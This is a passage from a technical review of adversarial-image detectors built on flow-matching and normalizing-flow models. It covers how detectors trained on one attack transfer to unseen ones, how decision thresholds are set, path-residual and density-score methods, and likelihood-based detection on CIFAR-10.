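As of October 2026, no benchmark appears to compare flow-based detectors on unseen attacks. Tests of other attack-trained detectors show that transfer to unseen attacks can vary considerably.

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) trained a detector on statistics from the inner layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, using adversarial examples made with the L-BFGS optimisation method. The detector reached an AUC of 90.7% on new L-BFGS examples and 98.2% on images from an evolutionary algorithm, which was not used in training.

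However, the evolved images were patterns that people could not recognise but the classifier labelled confidently, not slightly altered photographs. Li and Li attribute the good result to how unnatural these images look, so it is weak evidence that detection would transfer to a fainter attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, run a more demanding test. Their detector uses a model to measure how well each image matches a fixed set of general descriptions, condenses the results into 43 numbers and passes them to a small network. They trained a separate network on each attack and also tested the PGD-trained one on the other attacks. The AUCs below are for CIFAR-10 and one of three image encoders.

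| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 99.59% | 90.35% |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 98.58% | 95.07% |
| Spatial warping | 99.91% | 96.60% |
| AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) | 99.01% | 97.84% |

This detector catches CW inputs easily if it has trained on them, so the drop to 90.35% is a failure to transfer. CW inputs remain hard for FlowPure even after CW training. The two CW tests also use different values of κ. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's value of 10 requires a much more confident wrong answer than FlowPure's value of 0 and probably produces larger changes to the input.

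Across three datasets and three encoders, all 36 transfer AUCs lie between 90.13% and 99.81%. Even within this range, a fall in AUC from 99.59% to 90.35% would cut the TPR at a 1% FPR from 92% to 31% under the equal-variance normal model.

An older detector tested in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also missed many CW examples. It measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from typical clean data after allowing for how much the data vary in each direction. After training on PGD and a simpler gradient attack, the detector caught 51% of CW examples, compared with at least 80% for each of three other unseen attacks. The paper's new method caught all the CW examples in the same test.

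A second experiment in that paper changed the classifier under attack as well, and the Mahalanobis detector then caught only 17% of CW examples. Collaert and colleagues did not test FlowPure this way, because they used the same type of classifier for training and testing. An attack follows the gradients of a particular classifier, so the same algorithm may leave a different pattern when it targets another one.

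Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, tested transfer in both directions, as in the FlowPure experiment. They computed 51 simple image statistics, such as the share of high-frequency content and the density of edges, and trained three kinds of small classifier on them. Detectors trained on CW and tested on PGD did better than those trained on PGD and tested on CW:

| Classifier | CW-trained, tested on PGD | PGD-trained, tested on CW |
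|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 98.35% | 98.00% |
| Small neural network | 99.30% | 95.75% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 99.35% | 91.60% |

These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold. As in FlowPure's detection results, transfer from CW to PGD is easier than the reverse, although the gap for the support vector machine is too small to mean much.

A long list of test attacks can make a detector seem to transfer better than it does if many of them resemble the training attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one attack and tested it on eight. When trained on FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on the other gradient-based attacks. Several of these, including PGD, are multi-step variants of FGSM. On TIPIM, which the paper describes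 as more like a physical disturbance, the detector's macro-F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) was only 84.39%. Transfer from FGSM to PGD is a much easier test than transfer from PGD to CW.

### When the threshold does not transfer

On CW, the XGBoost detector had an AUC of 99.80% but an accuracy of only 91.60%. It ranked almost every CW image above almost every clean one, yet misclassified about one image in twelve. The gap is probably due to the decision threshold, which affects accuracy but not AUC.

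Suppose that clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores under the training attack have mean 8, and scores under a weaker attack have mean 4, both with variance 1. A detector trained to separate clean inputs from the training attack may put its threshold at 4, halfway between the clean and training-attack means.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR on training attack | TPR on weaker attack |
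|---|---|---|---|
| 4, halfway to the training attack | 0.003% | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 2.33, set for a 1% FPR | 1% | over 99.99% | 95% |

The AUC for the weaker attack is 0.998 in both rows. At a threshold of 4, the detector misses half of the weaker attacks, and its results on the training attack would not show this.

Something similar probably happened to the XGBoost detector. Yang and colleagues found that it was 99.85% accurate on PGD, the attack it was trained on. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its FPR was therefore at most 0.3%. If the clean images in the CW test were similar, nearly all of its mistakes there were missed attacks, and it missed about one CW image in six.

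A weak training attack can cause the opposite error. Suppose the training attack's scores have mean 2, and the operator chooses a threshold that catches 95% of them. The threshold is then about 0.36, and the detector flags 36% of clean inputs. It would catch almost every stronger attack, but few operators could tolerate so many false alarms.

A velocity score is particularly prone to this problem because it grows with the size of the perturbation. PGD inputs score far above clean ones, so many thresholds separate the two almost perfectly, but the choice among those thresholds could determine how many CW inputs go undetected.

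Setting the threshold on clean data avoids tying it to one attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets it on separate clean images at a target FPR of 2%, then keeps it fixed for every test attack. This controls the FPR as long as future clean inputs resemble those images, but it doesn't guarantee any particular TPR on a new attack. FlowPure's TPRs at FPRs of 5%, 3% and 1% also use thresholds set from clean scores, so they are more informative here than accuracy would be.

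Detection rates can differ widely between attacks even with a single threshold. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports accuracies above 90% at a single threshold for JSMA and DeepFool. Accuracy did not exceed 75% for BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random start, or for an attack that changes a single pixel. The experiment compared several thresholds on these same attacks, so an operator who has to choose a threshold in advance may get somewhat lower accuracy.

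### What might make a detector transfer

FlowPure's PGD training varies the budget from 0 to 0.05. This prepares the flow for stronger and weaker versions of PGD, but not necessarily for a different kind of perturbation. Collaert and colleagues report no results for a flow trained at a fixed budget, so it isn't clear how much the variation helps.

Training on several attacks is the obvious next step. For a flow, the ideal velocity at t = 0 would then be

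$$v^*(x,0) = -\sum_k P(k \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_k[\delta \mid x]$$

where P(k | x) is the probability that attack k produced the input x, and E_k is the average over that attack's perturbations. Unaltered images can join the mixture as an "attack" with δ = 0. This would be useful for detection, because the velocity shrinks when the input is probably clean, even if parts of it resemble a perturbation. The weak PGD examples in FlowPure's training probably have some of this effect already.

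However, training on a simple mixture would put little emphasis on CW. In an even mix of PGD at 8/255 and CW, the CW pairs would contribute only a percent or two of the squared error of a network that predicted no change. Weighting those pairs more heavily would help, but it would also pull the predicted corrections towards those typical of CW.

Good results on a mixture of attacks would still not show that a detector transfers to attacks it wasn't trained on. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes a detector based on a classifier's internal computations, tests the two separately. It uses the term "multi-attack robustness" for training on a mixture and testing on each attack in it. To test transfer, it trains on attacks that have full access to the classifier and tests on attacks that don't, then swaps the two groups. A comparable test for a flow detector would be to train on PGD and CW and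 then measure the TPR on Square.

The case for larger training perturbations is less clear. The PGD-trained flow's results on CIFAR-100 suggest that they help purification. But in the normal model, they also reduce the relative weight of directions in which clean images vary little, where a faint attack is easiest to detect. The best training attack for a purifier may therefore not be the best for a detector.

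Training on CW takes about six times as long as training on PGD. Collaert and colleagues suggest exploring faster training attacks because the PGD-trained flow purifies CW inputs well. For detection, the case for using a faster attack depends on the difference between the PGD-trained and CW-trained flows' TPRs on CW at the same low FPR, which they don't report.

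## Velocity statistics from flows trained on clean data alone

Training a flow only on clean images requires neither a training attack nor a classifier to attack. An operator who already has a generative flow for the right kind of image could use it without further training. However, it is hard to find a quantity in such a flow that responds to small changes to an image. FlowPure's velocity score, which is read at t = 0, doesn't work here because an ordinary flow's velocity at that time contains almost no information about an attack.

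### Why neither end of an ordinary flow helps

An ordinary generative flow starts from Gaussian noise drawn independently of the images, so its ideal velocity at t = 0, as noted earlier, only points from the input to the average image. At t = 1, the position is the image itself and gives no clue to the noise at the start of the path. The best guess at that noise is its mean, which is zero. The two ideal velocities are therefore

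$$v^*(x,0) = \mathbb{E}[x_1] - x, \qquad v^*(x,1) = x$$

The squared length of the second is the sum of the squared pixel values, which mostly measures brightness. It is 768 for a grey CIFAR image with every value at 0.5. Raising every value to 0.505 adds about 15, while a PGD perturbation at 8/255 adds at most about 3 if its pattern is unrelated to the image. The velocity at t = 0 has much the same problem, because ordinary photographs vary widely in their distance from the average image.

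The normal model from the earlier sections shows what happens in between. Along a direction in which clean images vary with standard deviation s around zero, the ideal velocity is

$$v^*(x,t) = \frac{t s^2 - (1-t)}{(1-t)^2 + t^2 s^2}\; x$$

The squared velocity is then x² times a weight that depends on the time and on s:

| Time t | Weight at s = 0.01 | Weight at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
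| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.97 | 905 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At either end of the range of t, every direction has the same weight, so natural variation in broad patterns hides a faint attack. At t = 0.97, a shift in the narrow direction counts about 2,000 times as much as an equal shift in the broad direction.

A detector has to add noise to an image before feeding it into the network at t = 0.97, or else use a flow with a different source. For that value of t, the network was trained only on images with a little noise mixed in, so its output for a noise-free image could be almost anything.

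### FlowPure's two Gaussian variants

The first version of FlowPure changes the source. Collaert and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 to clean images, and the flow learns to move each noisy image back to its clean original. This is the same paired training as before, with plain noise in place of an attack. For a single noise level σ, the ideal velocity at t = 0 is

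$$v^*(x,0) = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{clean}} \mid x] - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x)$$

where p_σ is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient ∇ log p_σ(x) is the density score. It points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and it is long where a small step would make the image much more probable. The second equality is Tweedie's formula, a standard result about removing Gaussian noise.

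In the normal model, this velocity is −σ²/(σ² + s²) times x. The factor multiplying x is the same as the response factor of an attack-trained flow, with the noise level σ replacing the size of the training perturbations. With noise of 0.03, a direction with s = 0.01 would get about 8,000 times the weight of one with s = 0.3. With noise of 0.3, it would get four times the weight, and broad natural variation would dominate the score.

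The variant trains on a range of noise levels, so its ideal velocity averages over the levels that could have produced the input. The network can probably estimate the level quite well from thousands of pixel values. It may process a PGD image as it would a photograph with noise of about 0.03, and the velocity would then be noticeably longer than for a clean photograph.

The later version of FlowPure replaces this model with an ordinary generative flow from noise to images. To purify an input, it starts at t = 0.85 with a mixture of 85% input and 15% noise, then takes ten steps to t = 1. Before each step it adds fresh noise, which raises the noise share by half, for example from 15% to 22.5%. The randomness is meant to make the defence harder to attack.

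On CIFAR-10, this purifier restores accuracy to 88.81% under PGD and 89.44% under CW, compared with 89.60% on clean images. Results are similar for the attacks in AutoAttack. The added noise therefore removes nearly all of the attacks' effect on the classifier, as a purifier should, but a detector needs some trace of the attack to remain.

No one has published detection results for either variant. Collaert and colleagues report detection results only for the PGD-trained and CW-trained flows. The endpoint argument rules out the later variant's velocity at t = 0 as a useful score. The first variant's velocity seems worth testing because it needs one network evaluation and no adversarial examples, and the code for comparing it with the attack-trained flows already exists.

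### Converting a velocity into a density score

An ordinary flow also contains a density score at every time strictly between 0 and 1. On a straight path, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1, so the starting noise is x_0 = x_t − t (x_1 − x_0). Averaging over all the paths through a point x gives the expected noise there, x − t v*(x,t). Tweedie's formula gives the same expected noise as −(1 − t) times the density score. Setting the two equal gives

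$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{t\, v^*(x,t) - x}{1-t}$$

where p_t is the density of images after mixing with noise at time t. The proofs in *Flow Mismatching* contain both halves of this conversion. It allows a detector designed for density scores to run on a flow without any retraining.

A detector designed for a diffusion model also needs its noise levels converted to flow times. If the diffusion model multiplies the image by a and the noise by b, the matching flow time is t = a/(a + b). The detector divides the noisy image by a + b before giving it to the flow, then divides the resulting density score by a + b.

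The conversion is exact for the ideal velocity, but it magnifies the errors of a trained network by t/(1 − t). That factor is 1 at t = 0.5, 32 at t = 0.97 and 99 at t = 0.99. The density score is therefore least reliable at low noise levels, where faint perturbations should be easiest to see.

### The path residual

*Flow Mismatching* compares two velocities instead. Let y now stand for the image under test, not its label. The method trains a flow on normal images only and scores y as follows:

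1. Draw Gaussian noise x_0 and choose a time t.
2. Mix the noise and the image to get x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t y.
3. Evaluate the network's velocity v(x_t, t) and subtract the straight-line velocity y − x_0, which is known because the detector drew the noise itself.
4. At each pixel, add up the squared differences over the three colour channels. This is the path residual.
5. Repeat with ten noise draws and keep the smallest residual at each pixel.
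6. Do the same at ten evenly spaced times from 1/11 to 10/11, multiply each result by t² and average them into a heatmap.

The method smooths the heatmap, then scores the whole image by adding the highest pixel value to the mean of the top 1% of pixels. With the default settings, this takes 100 network evaluations per image.

The weight t² has a simple meaning. If one replaces the true velocity with the network's, the formula for the starting noise gives an estimate x̂_0 = x_t − t v(x_t, t), and

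$$t^2\, \|v(x_t,t) - (y - x_0)\|^2 = \|\hat{x}_0 - x_0\|^2$$

The weighted residual is the error in estimating the noise that the detector has just added. On ordinary images, a good model separates this noise from the picture fairly well. If y contains something that ordinary images do not, the model includes part of it in the noise estimate, which makes the estimate less accurate.

Measuring the error this way also makes textured areas less likely to get high scores merely because they vary a lot. In one Gaussian example, *Flow Mismatching* compares pixels with natural standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Their average scores on normal images differ by a factor of about 9, whereas they would differ by a factor of about 250 if the method measured errors in the reconstructed image.

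Taking the minimum over ten draws suppresses false alarms. A normal pixel that exceeds some level in 30% of draws has a probability of about 0.000006 of exceeding it in all ten. However, an abnormal pixel that exceeds the level in 90% of draws does so in all ten only 35% of the time. The minimum therefore works better for visible defects, which raise the residual whatever the noise, than for faint perturbations.

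### Uncertainty and divergence

Even a perfect model makes errors on clean images. Under heavy noise, nobody could recover the individual blades in a photograph of grass, however much they knew about grass. *Flow Mismatching* separates this unavoidable error from the part caused by abnormal images. For the ideal velocity of a flow trained on normal images, the average weighted residual is

$$\underbrace{\frac{t^2}{(1-t)^2}\, D(t)}_{\text{denoising uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-t)^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log q_t(x_t) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{Fisher-divergence term}}$$

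Here p_t is the density of normal images after mixing with noise, and q_t is the corresponding density for the test images. D(t) is the mean squared error in estimating the test image from x_t with full knowledge of the test distribution, so it measures how much of the image the noise has permanently destroyed. The expectation in the second term is the Fisher divergence, the mean squared difference between the scores of p_t and q_t. It is zero if the test images follow the same distribution as the normal ones.

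The two terms add because the error that remains with full knowledge of the test distribution averages to zero at every x_t, so the cross term is zero. The uncertainty term can't exceed 1 per pixel value at any time, in the units of the added noise.

This explains why a flow trained only on clean images can respond to attacked ones, but it applies to averages over groups of images, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular attacked image will score higher than a particular clean one. The uncertainty differs from image to image, and a busy clean photograph may have a higher residual than an attacked photograph of plain sky.

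The formula also assumes the ideal velocity. A real network can make errors that cancel part of the signal, because low error on normal images barely constrains its output elsewhere. *Flow Mismatching* includes an experiment with two-dimensional points on a semicircle, where the ideal velocity can be computed. At one point far outside, the network's errors removed 85% of the residual that the ideal velocity would give. Points at medium and far distances still all scored above normal ones, but for nearby points the AUC fell from 0.992 with the ideal velocity to 0.980 with the network. Adversarial examples are much more like the nearby points than the distant ones.

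### Results on industrial defects

The experiments use two collections of product photographs, MVTec-AD with 15 categories and VisA with 12. The training sets contain only normal images, and the test sets include both normal and defective items. All images are 128 × 128 pixels.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Image AUC | Best other method | Pixel AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 3,629 | 1,725 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
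| VisA | 8,659 | 2,162 | 98.0% | 94.8% | 97.5% |

The image AUC measures how well the score identifies defective items, and the pixel AUC measures how well the heatmap locates the defects. On VisA, several competing methods have a higher pixel AUC, up to 98.8%. The competing methods' figures come from their published settings, not from new runs at the same resolution, so the 0.2-point lead on MVTec-AD means little.

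A comparison among flow-based methods on MVTec-AD is better controlled because most of them use the same network. A detector that reconstructs the image and compares it with the original reached an image AUC of 96.6%, about two points below the path residual.

These results on manufacturing defects are not evidence about adversarial images. Defects are real changes to an object, and nobody has optimised them to be faint. The normal images of one product also look far more alike than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so almost any departure from the pattern is suspicious. A flow for general photographs has to accept much more variation.

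The default model also receives the product category as an input. Factory operators know which product is on the line, but a system under attack has only the classifier's prediction, which may be wrong. A second model trained without category labels still performed well on the two datasets, so the method doesn't depend on the labels.

The image score would probably need changing too. It uses only the most abnormal 1% of pixels, which makes sense for a scratch. That is about ten pixels in a CIFAR image, but a PGD perturbation covers nearly the whole image. Averaging over all pixels would use much more of the evidence.

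### Noise at the scale of an attack

Dividing the mixture x_t by t gives y + σ_t x_0, where σ_t = (1 − t)/t. The network therefore receives the equivalent of the image with noise of standard deviation σ_t on every value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this noise matches a change of 8/255 when

$$\frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{8}{255}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \approx 0.97$$

The largest t that *Flow Mismatching* uses is 10/11, or about 0.91. On this pixel scale, the noise there is still about 25/255, three times as large as the attack. But *Flow Mismatching* divides pixel values by their standard deviation in the training set, which changes the scale. If the standard deviation were 0.25, an 8/255 change would match the noise at t = 0.89, within the default range.

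An attack smaller than the noise on each pixel can still be detectable across the whole image, because many small pieces of evidence add up. In the normal model, each direction contributes an average of s²/(s² + σ_t²) to the weighted residual of a clean image. A perturbation of standard deviation τ adds

$$\frac{\tau^2 \sigma_t^2}{(s^2 + \sigma_t^2)^2}$$

Suppose an image has 2,000 directions with s = 0.01 and 1,000 with s = 0.3, and the detector sums the residuals over all 3,000. The table shows how far an attack raises the total for one noise draw, in standard deviations of the clean total. It uses τ = 0.03 for PGD and 0.0038 for CW.

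| Time t | Noise per value | Shift under PGD | Shift under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 255/255 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 45/255 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 0.91 | 25/255 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.97 | 8/255 | 35 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.6/255 | 82 | 1.3 |

At t = 0.91, the PGD change is about a third of the noise on each value, yet the total shifts by 4.5 standard deviations. With a hundredth as many directions, the shift would be a tenth as large. Averaging over several noise draws would increase the shifts at late times, because most of the randomness in the broad directions at those times comes from the noise.

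The figures are far too optimistic for real photographs because they assume a perfect network and clean images that all vary to the same degree. Differences between photographs can easily exceed 14% of a score, as the arithmetic for the attack-trained detector showed. The numbers matter less than the pattern, which is that late times are much better for detecting faint attacks, though CW is hard to detect even then.

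Scoring too late also weakens the signal. In this example, the PGD shift falls back to 2.3 standard deviations by t = 0.999, because the added noise is then too small for the model to distinguish from the finest natural detail. If training draws t uniformly, only 1% of training examples have t > 0.99, so the network gets little training in the most useful range. A clean-trained detector for attacks would benefit from more frequent training and scoring at late times.

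### The closest test on adversarial images

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a flow-matching detector trained only on clean data on adversarial images. The closest work uses diffusion models, which also estimate density scores at many noise levels. In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the density score of the input alone, which earlier detectors used, is too sensitive because one sample provides too little information.

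To remedy this, they add different amounts of noise to the input, calculate the density score of each noisy version with a pretrained diffusion model, and average the results. This average, the expected perturbation score, is a vector with as many entries as the image has pixel values.

Zhang and colleagues average the vectors first, whereas the path residual squares each error before combining them. Averaging first means that randomly directed contributions from the added noise tend to cancel. In the normal model, the average at a single noise level σ is −y/(s² + σ²), apart from a constant factor. Its squared length gives the directions the same relative weights as the first Gaussian variant of FlowPure. These weights emphasise fine patterns at low noise and bring in broader ones at high noise.

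The detector classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of clean images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD measures the distance between two sets of samples with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. For two sets A and B, the squared MMD is the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between them.

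With a single test image and a common kind of kernel, the first two parts don't depend on the image, so the detection score depends only on how dissimilar the image's vector is from those of the clean reference images. If someone tunes the kernel on adversarial examples, the detector is no longer trained on clean data alone, even though the diffusion model is.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this discrepancy is larger between natural and adversarial samples than among natural samples, and they report superior detection in extensive experiments. The proof supports treating a larger discrepancy as a sign of an attack, which is useful when a detector can't be tuned on attacks, but it doesn't establish what share of attacks would exceed a usable threshold.

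With the velocity conversion, the same detector can run on a flow, but whether it would work as well is an open question. A flow and a diffusion model trained on the same images should have the same ideal density scores, so any difference would come from the networks' errors, which the conversion magnifies at low noise.

Newer work in this line often tests groups of inputs. *USAD* (2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test that compares a set of queries with clean examples, and notes that earlier tests of this kind mostly used MMD. Like the early batch test of Grosse and colleagues, such a test can detect a shift too small to detect in a single image. A false alarm means declaring a whole set of clean queries adversarial, so the test's error rates aren't comparable with the TPR and FPR of a detector for single images. The test loses power if an attacker hides a few adversarial inputs among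 many ordinary ones.

### A one-step detector with a robustness guarantee

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, simplify the idea much further. Their detector, TCCM, is for tabular data such as financial or medical records. Its flow runs from normal data to a single point, the origin. For a record z and any time t, the network f learns to output the vector that leads straight there, which is −z. The detection score is the length of the remaining error at one fixed time:

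$$S(z) = \|f(z,t) + z\|$$

This takes one network evaluation. Each entry of the error vector corresponds to one column of the table, so an analyst can see which values made a record look unusual. On the 47 datasets of ADBench, a standard benchmark for anomaly detection, TCCM ranked first of 45 methods in AUC. It scored records on average 1,573 times faster than its closest competitor in accuracy, a diffusion-based method.

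This is an extreme case of the endpoint problem. The target −z depends only on the input, so a network that learned to negate its input would have no training error and give every record a score of zero. Detection works only because the network learns this rule well on normal data and badly elsewhere. That seems to happen with small networks and tabular data, but it is hard to rely on.

TCCM appears to work less well on images. *Flow Mismatching* adapted it to images, using the same kind of network as for its own method, and reported an image AUC of only 63.9% on MVTec-AD. The network was a U-Net, whose shortcuts pass fine detail almost directly from input to output. This makes copying easy and may explain the poor result.

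Li and colleagues also prove that the score is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a small change in the input can change the score only by a limited amount. One can see why from the formula. Assume that, at the fixed time, changing the input by δ changes the network's output by at most L times the length of δ. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|S(z+\delta) - S(z)| \le (L+1)\,\|\delta\|$$

The result limits how much the detection score can change. It doesn't cover any classifier's label or guarantee a particular TPR or FPR. The limit also weakens as L grows. If each of three layers can stretch a difference five-fold, L could be as high as 125, and the limit would allow almost any change in the score.

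This property helps anomaly detection, because someone who wants to hide a fraudulent record can't lower its score much with a tiny edit. But it makes adversarial examples harder to detect, because the attacker starts from a clean image with a low score and needs only a tiny edit to change the classifier's answer. With L = 1, a CW perturbation of length 0.21 can raise the score by at most 0.42. If clean scores vary by more than that, the detector will miss most such attacks.

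## Likelihood as a detection score

A flow can also compute how likely an input is under its learned distribution. If attacked images are less likely than ordinary ones, a detector could flag any image whose likelihood is too low. Such a detector needs only clean training data. The published tests suggest that scores based on a flow's likelihood can detect large PGD changes but do little better than chance on CW attacks.

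### The likelihood formulas

Let f be the invertible network that turns an image x into a latent vector z = f(x), and let p_Z be the density of the latent vectors, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula gives the log-density of the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first part, the latent term, measures how plausible the latent vector is. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, z = (x − 3)/2 halves every distance, so the volume term is log(1/2) = −0.69. At x = 5, the latent value is 1 and the latent term is −1.42, so the log-density is −1.42 − 0.69 = −2.11 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

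For a CIFAR-10 image, the determinant is that of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of derivatives. Two widely used normalizing flows, RealNVP and Glow, avoid computing this determinant directly by using coupling layers. Each layer leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for each remaining value, which becomes (x + t) · exp(s). The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the values of s.

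In a continuous normalizing flow, the volume correction builds up along the path. *FlowGuard* uses this version of the formula:

$$\log p_1(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(z_t,t)\,dt$$

Here p_0 is the source density, and z_0 is the starting point that the detector finds by solving the flow's equation backwards from the image. The divergence ∇·v is the sum of the derivatives ∂v_i/∂x_i, one for each pixel value. Where it is positive, the flow spreads samples apart and the density falls. For example, the one-dimensional velocity v = x log 2 doubles every position between t = 0 and t = 1. Its divergence is log 2 throughout, so the log-density falls by log 2 ≈ 0.69, which halves the density as the distribution becomes twice as wide.

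### Estimating the divergence

Flow matching avoids computing the divergence during training, but a likelihood detector has to compute it for every input. Computing it exactly takes 3,072 backward passes through the network at each solver step, or 307,200 passes for one small image if the solver takes 100 steps.

The usual shortcut is Hutchinson's stochastic trace estimate. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of v, and let e be a random vector whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

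$$e^\top J e = \sum_i J_{ii} + \sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}\,e_i e_j$$

The first sum is the divergence, and the second averages to zero because the signs of different entries are independent. A single backward pass gives e^T J, so 100 steps need about 100 network evaluations and 100 backward passes, while FlowPure's velocity score needs one evaluation.

The second sum is noise, with variance ½ Σ (J_ij + J_ji)² over all i ≠ j. Suppose that in the normal model from the previous section, with 2,000 directions at s = 0.01 and 1,000 at s = 0.3, each direction is a pattern spread evenly over the pixels, and the detector uses the same random vector along the whole path. The estimated log-likelihood then has a standard deviation of about 124 nats around the correct value. Averaging over 16 random vectors would reduce this to 31 nats but require 16 times as many backward passes.

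A detector can get some of the benefit without extra computation by using the same random vectors for every image. In the normal model, J is the same for every image, so the error would also be the same and would cancel when the detector compares scores. In a real network, J depends on the image, so only part of the error cancels.

### Bits per dimension

Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension (BPD), the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values:

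$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log P(x)}{3072\,\log 2}$$

This is the average number of bits per value that an ideal compressor based on the model would need. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per value. P(x) is the probability of an image with whole-number intensity levels. For a density over values scaled from 0 to 1, the formula has an extra term of 8 bits.

Bits per dimension (BPD) makes large differences in likelihood look small because it divides the log-likelihood by the number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, 1 BPD is 2,129 nats, and a gap of only 0.1 BPD means one image is about 10^92 times as likely as another under the model.

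Pixel values come in 256 levels, and a flow could reach unlimited density by concentrating probability on exactly those levels. To prevent this, training adds uniform noise one level wide to every value, a step called dequantization. As a result, the same image gets a slightly different likelihood each time. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 levels, which is smaller than even a faint attack such as CW, which changes each value by roughly one level.

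### The low-likelihood hypothesis

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) proposed that adversarial examples mostly lie where the training distribution has low probability. Classifiers trained on the same data would all have seen few examples there, which could explain why one adversarial image often fools several of them.

PixelDefend tested likelihood as a detection score using PixelCNN, which is an autoregressive model, not a flow. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from those before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image. After training on clean CIFAR-10 images, it assigned systematically lower likelihoods to five kinds of altered image than to clean ones. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 8 intensity levels, using random noise, FGSM, BIM (essentially PGD), DeepFool (which looks for a nearby decision boundary) and CW.

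To turn the likelihood into a test, Song and colleagues ranked each input among the N training images:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{training images no more likely than the input}\}}{N+1}$$

A small p-value means that almost every training image has a higher likelihood than the input. The p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, as they should be. Detection worked especially well for random noise, FGSM and BIM. The p-values for DeepFool and CW also departed from uniform, but the results appear as plots without AUCs.

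The paper does give exact counts for random noise. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 exceeded 4.5 BPD, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. A threshold of 4.5 BPD would therefore have an excellent TPR of 98.7% at an FPR of 1.75%. But the noisy images are hardly adversarial, because the noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

Random noise is also easier to detect than an attack because its randomness sets a minimum BPD. The noise changes each value by one of 17 equally likely amounts, from −8 to +8, and encoding that choice takes at least log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits on average. Ignoring clipping at black and white, every model must therefore give noisy images at least 4.09 BPD on average, well above the 3.0 for clean test images. A PGD change depends largely on the image and the classifier, so this minimum doesn't apply to it. A model with no information about the classifier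 may still assign attacked images a high BPD, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Song and colleagues also used PixelCNN to purify images, and claimed 46% accuracy under attack for the purifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced that to 9%, but this result is little evidence of how well the likelihood detects ordinary attacks.

### An example in 3,072 dimensions

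Suppose images follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. The log-likelihood of an image x is then a constant minus half the squared length of x. Across clean samples, its standard deviation is √(3072/2), or about 39 nats.

If a change δ is unrelated to the image and has squared length 3.02, the maximum for PGD at 8/255, adding it lowers the average log-likelihood by half of 3.02, or about 1.5 nats. This is very small compared with the spread of 39 nats, so the AUC would be about 0.51.

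Real images vary much less in some directions than in others. If the standard deviation in a direction is s, a change of size a lowers the log-likelihood by a²/(2s²) on average. Suppose that a tenth of the attack's squared length, 0.302, falls in directions with s = 0.01. The drop is then

$$\frac{0.302}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 1510 \text{ nats}$$

If the model has learned the right standard deviations, clean log-likelihoods still vary by only about 39 nats, whatever those standard deviations are. The attack would then move an image's log-likelihood 38 standard deviations from the clean mean. A likelihood-based detector can therefore be useless or nearly perfect against the same attack, depending on the standard deviations the model learns for directions in which natural images barely vary.

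Clean photographs vary far more than this model allows, and Song and colleagues' counts give a rough estimate of the spread. If BPD is roughly normal with mean 3.0, and 1.75% of clean images exceed 4.5, the standard deviation is about 0.71 BPD, or 1,500 nats. A drop of 1,510 nats is then only about one standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.76 and a TPR of about 9% at a 1% FPR.

For a CW change of length 0.21 with the same share in the narrow directions, the drop would be only 22 nats.

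### Small changes can have a huge effect

An attack's effect on likelihood depends more on the share of it that falls in directions where the data vary little than on its total size. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, prove a simple version of this for a normal distribution. Starting from the mean, a change of a given length lowers the likelihood most when it is along the direction in which the data vary least.

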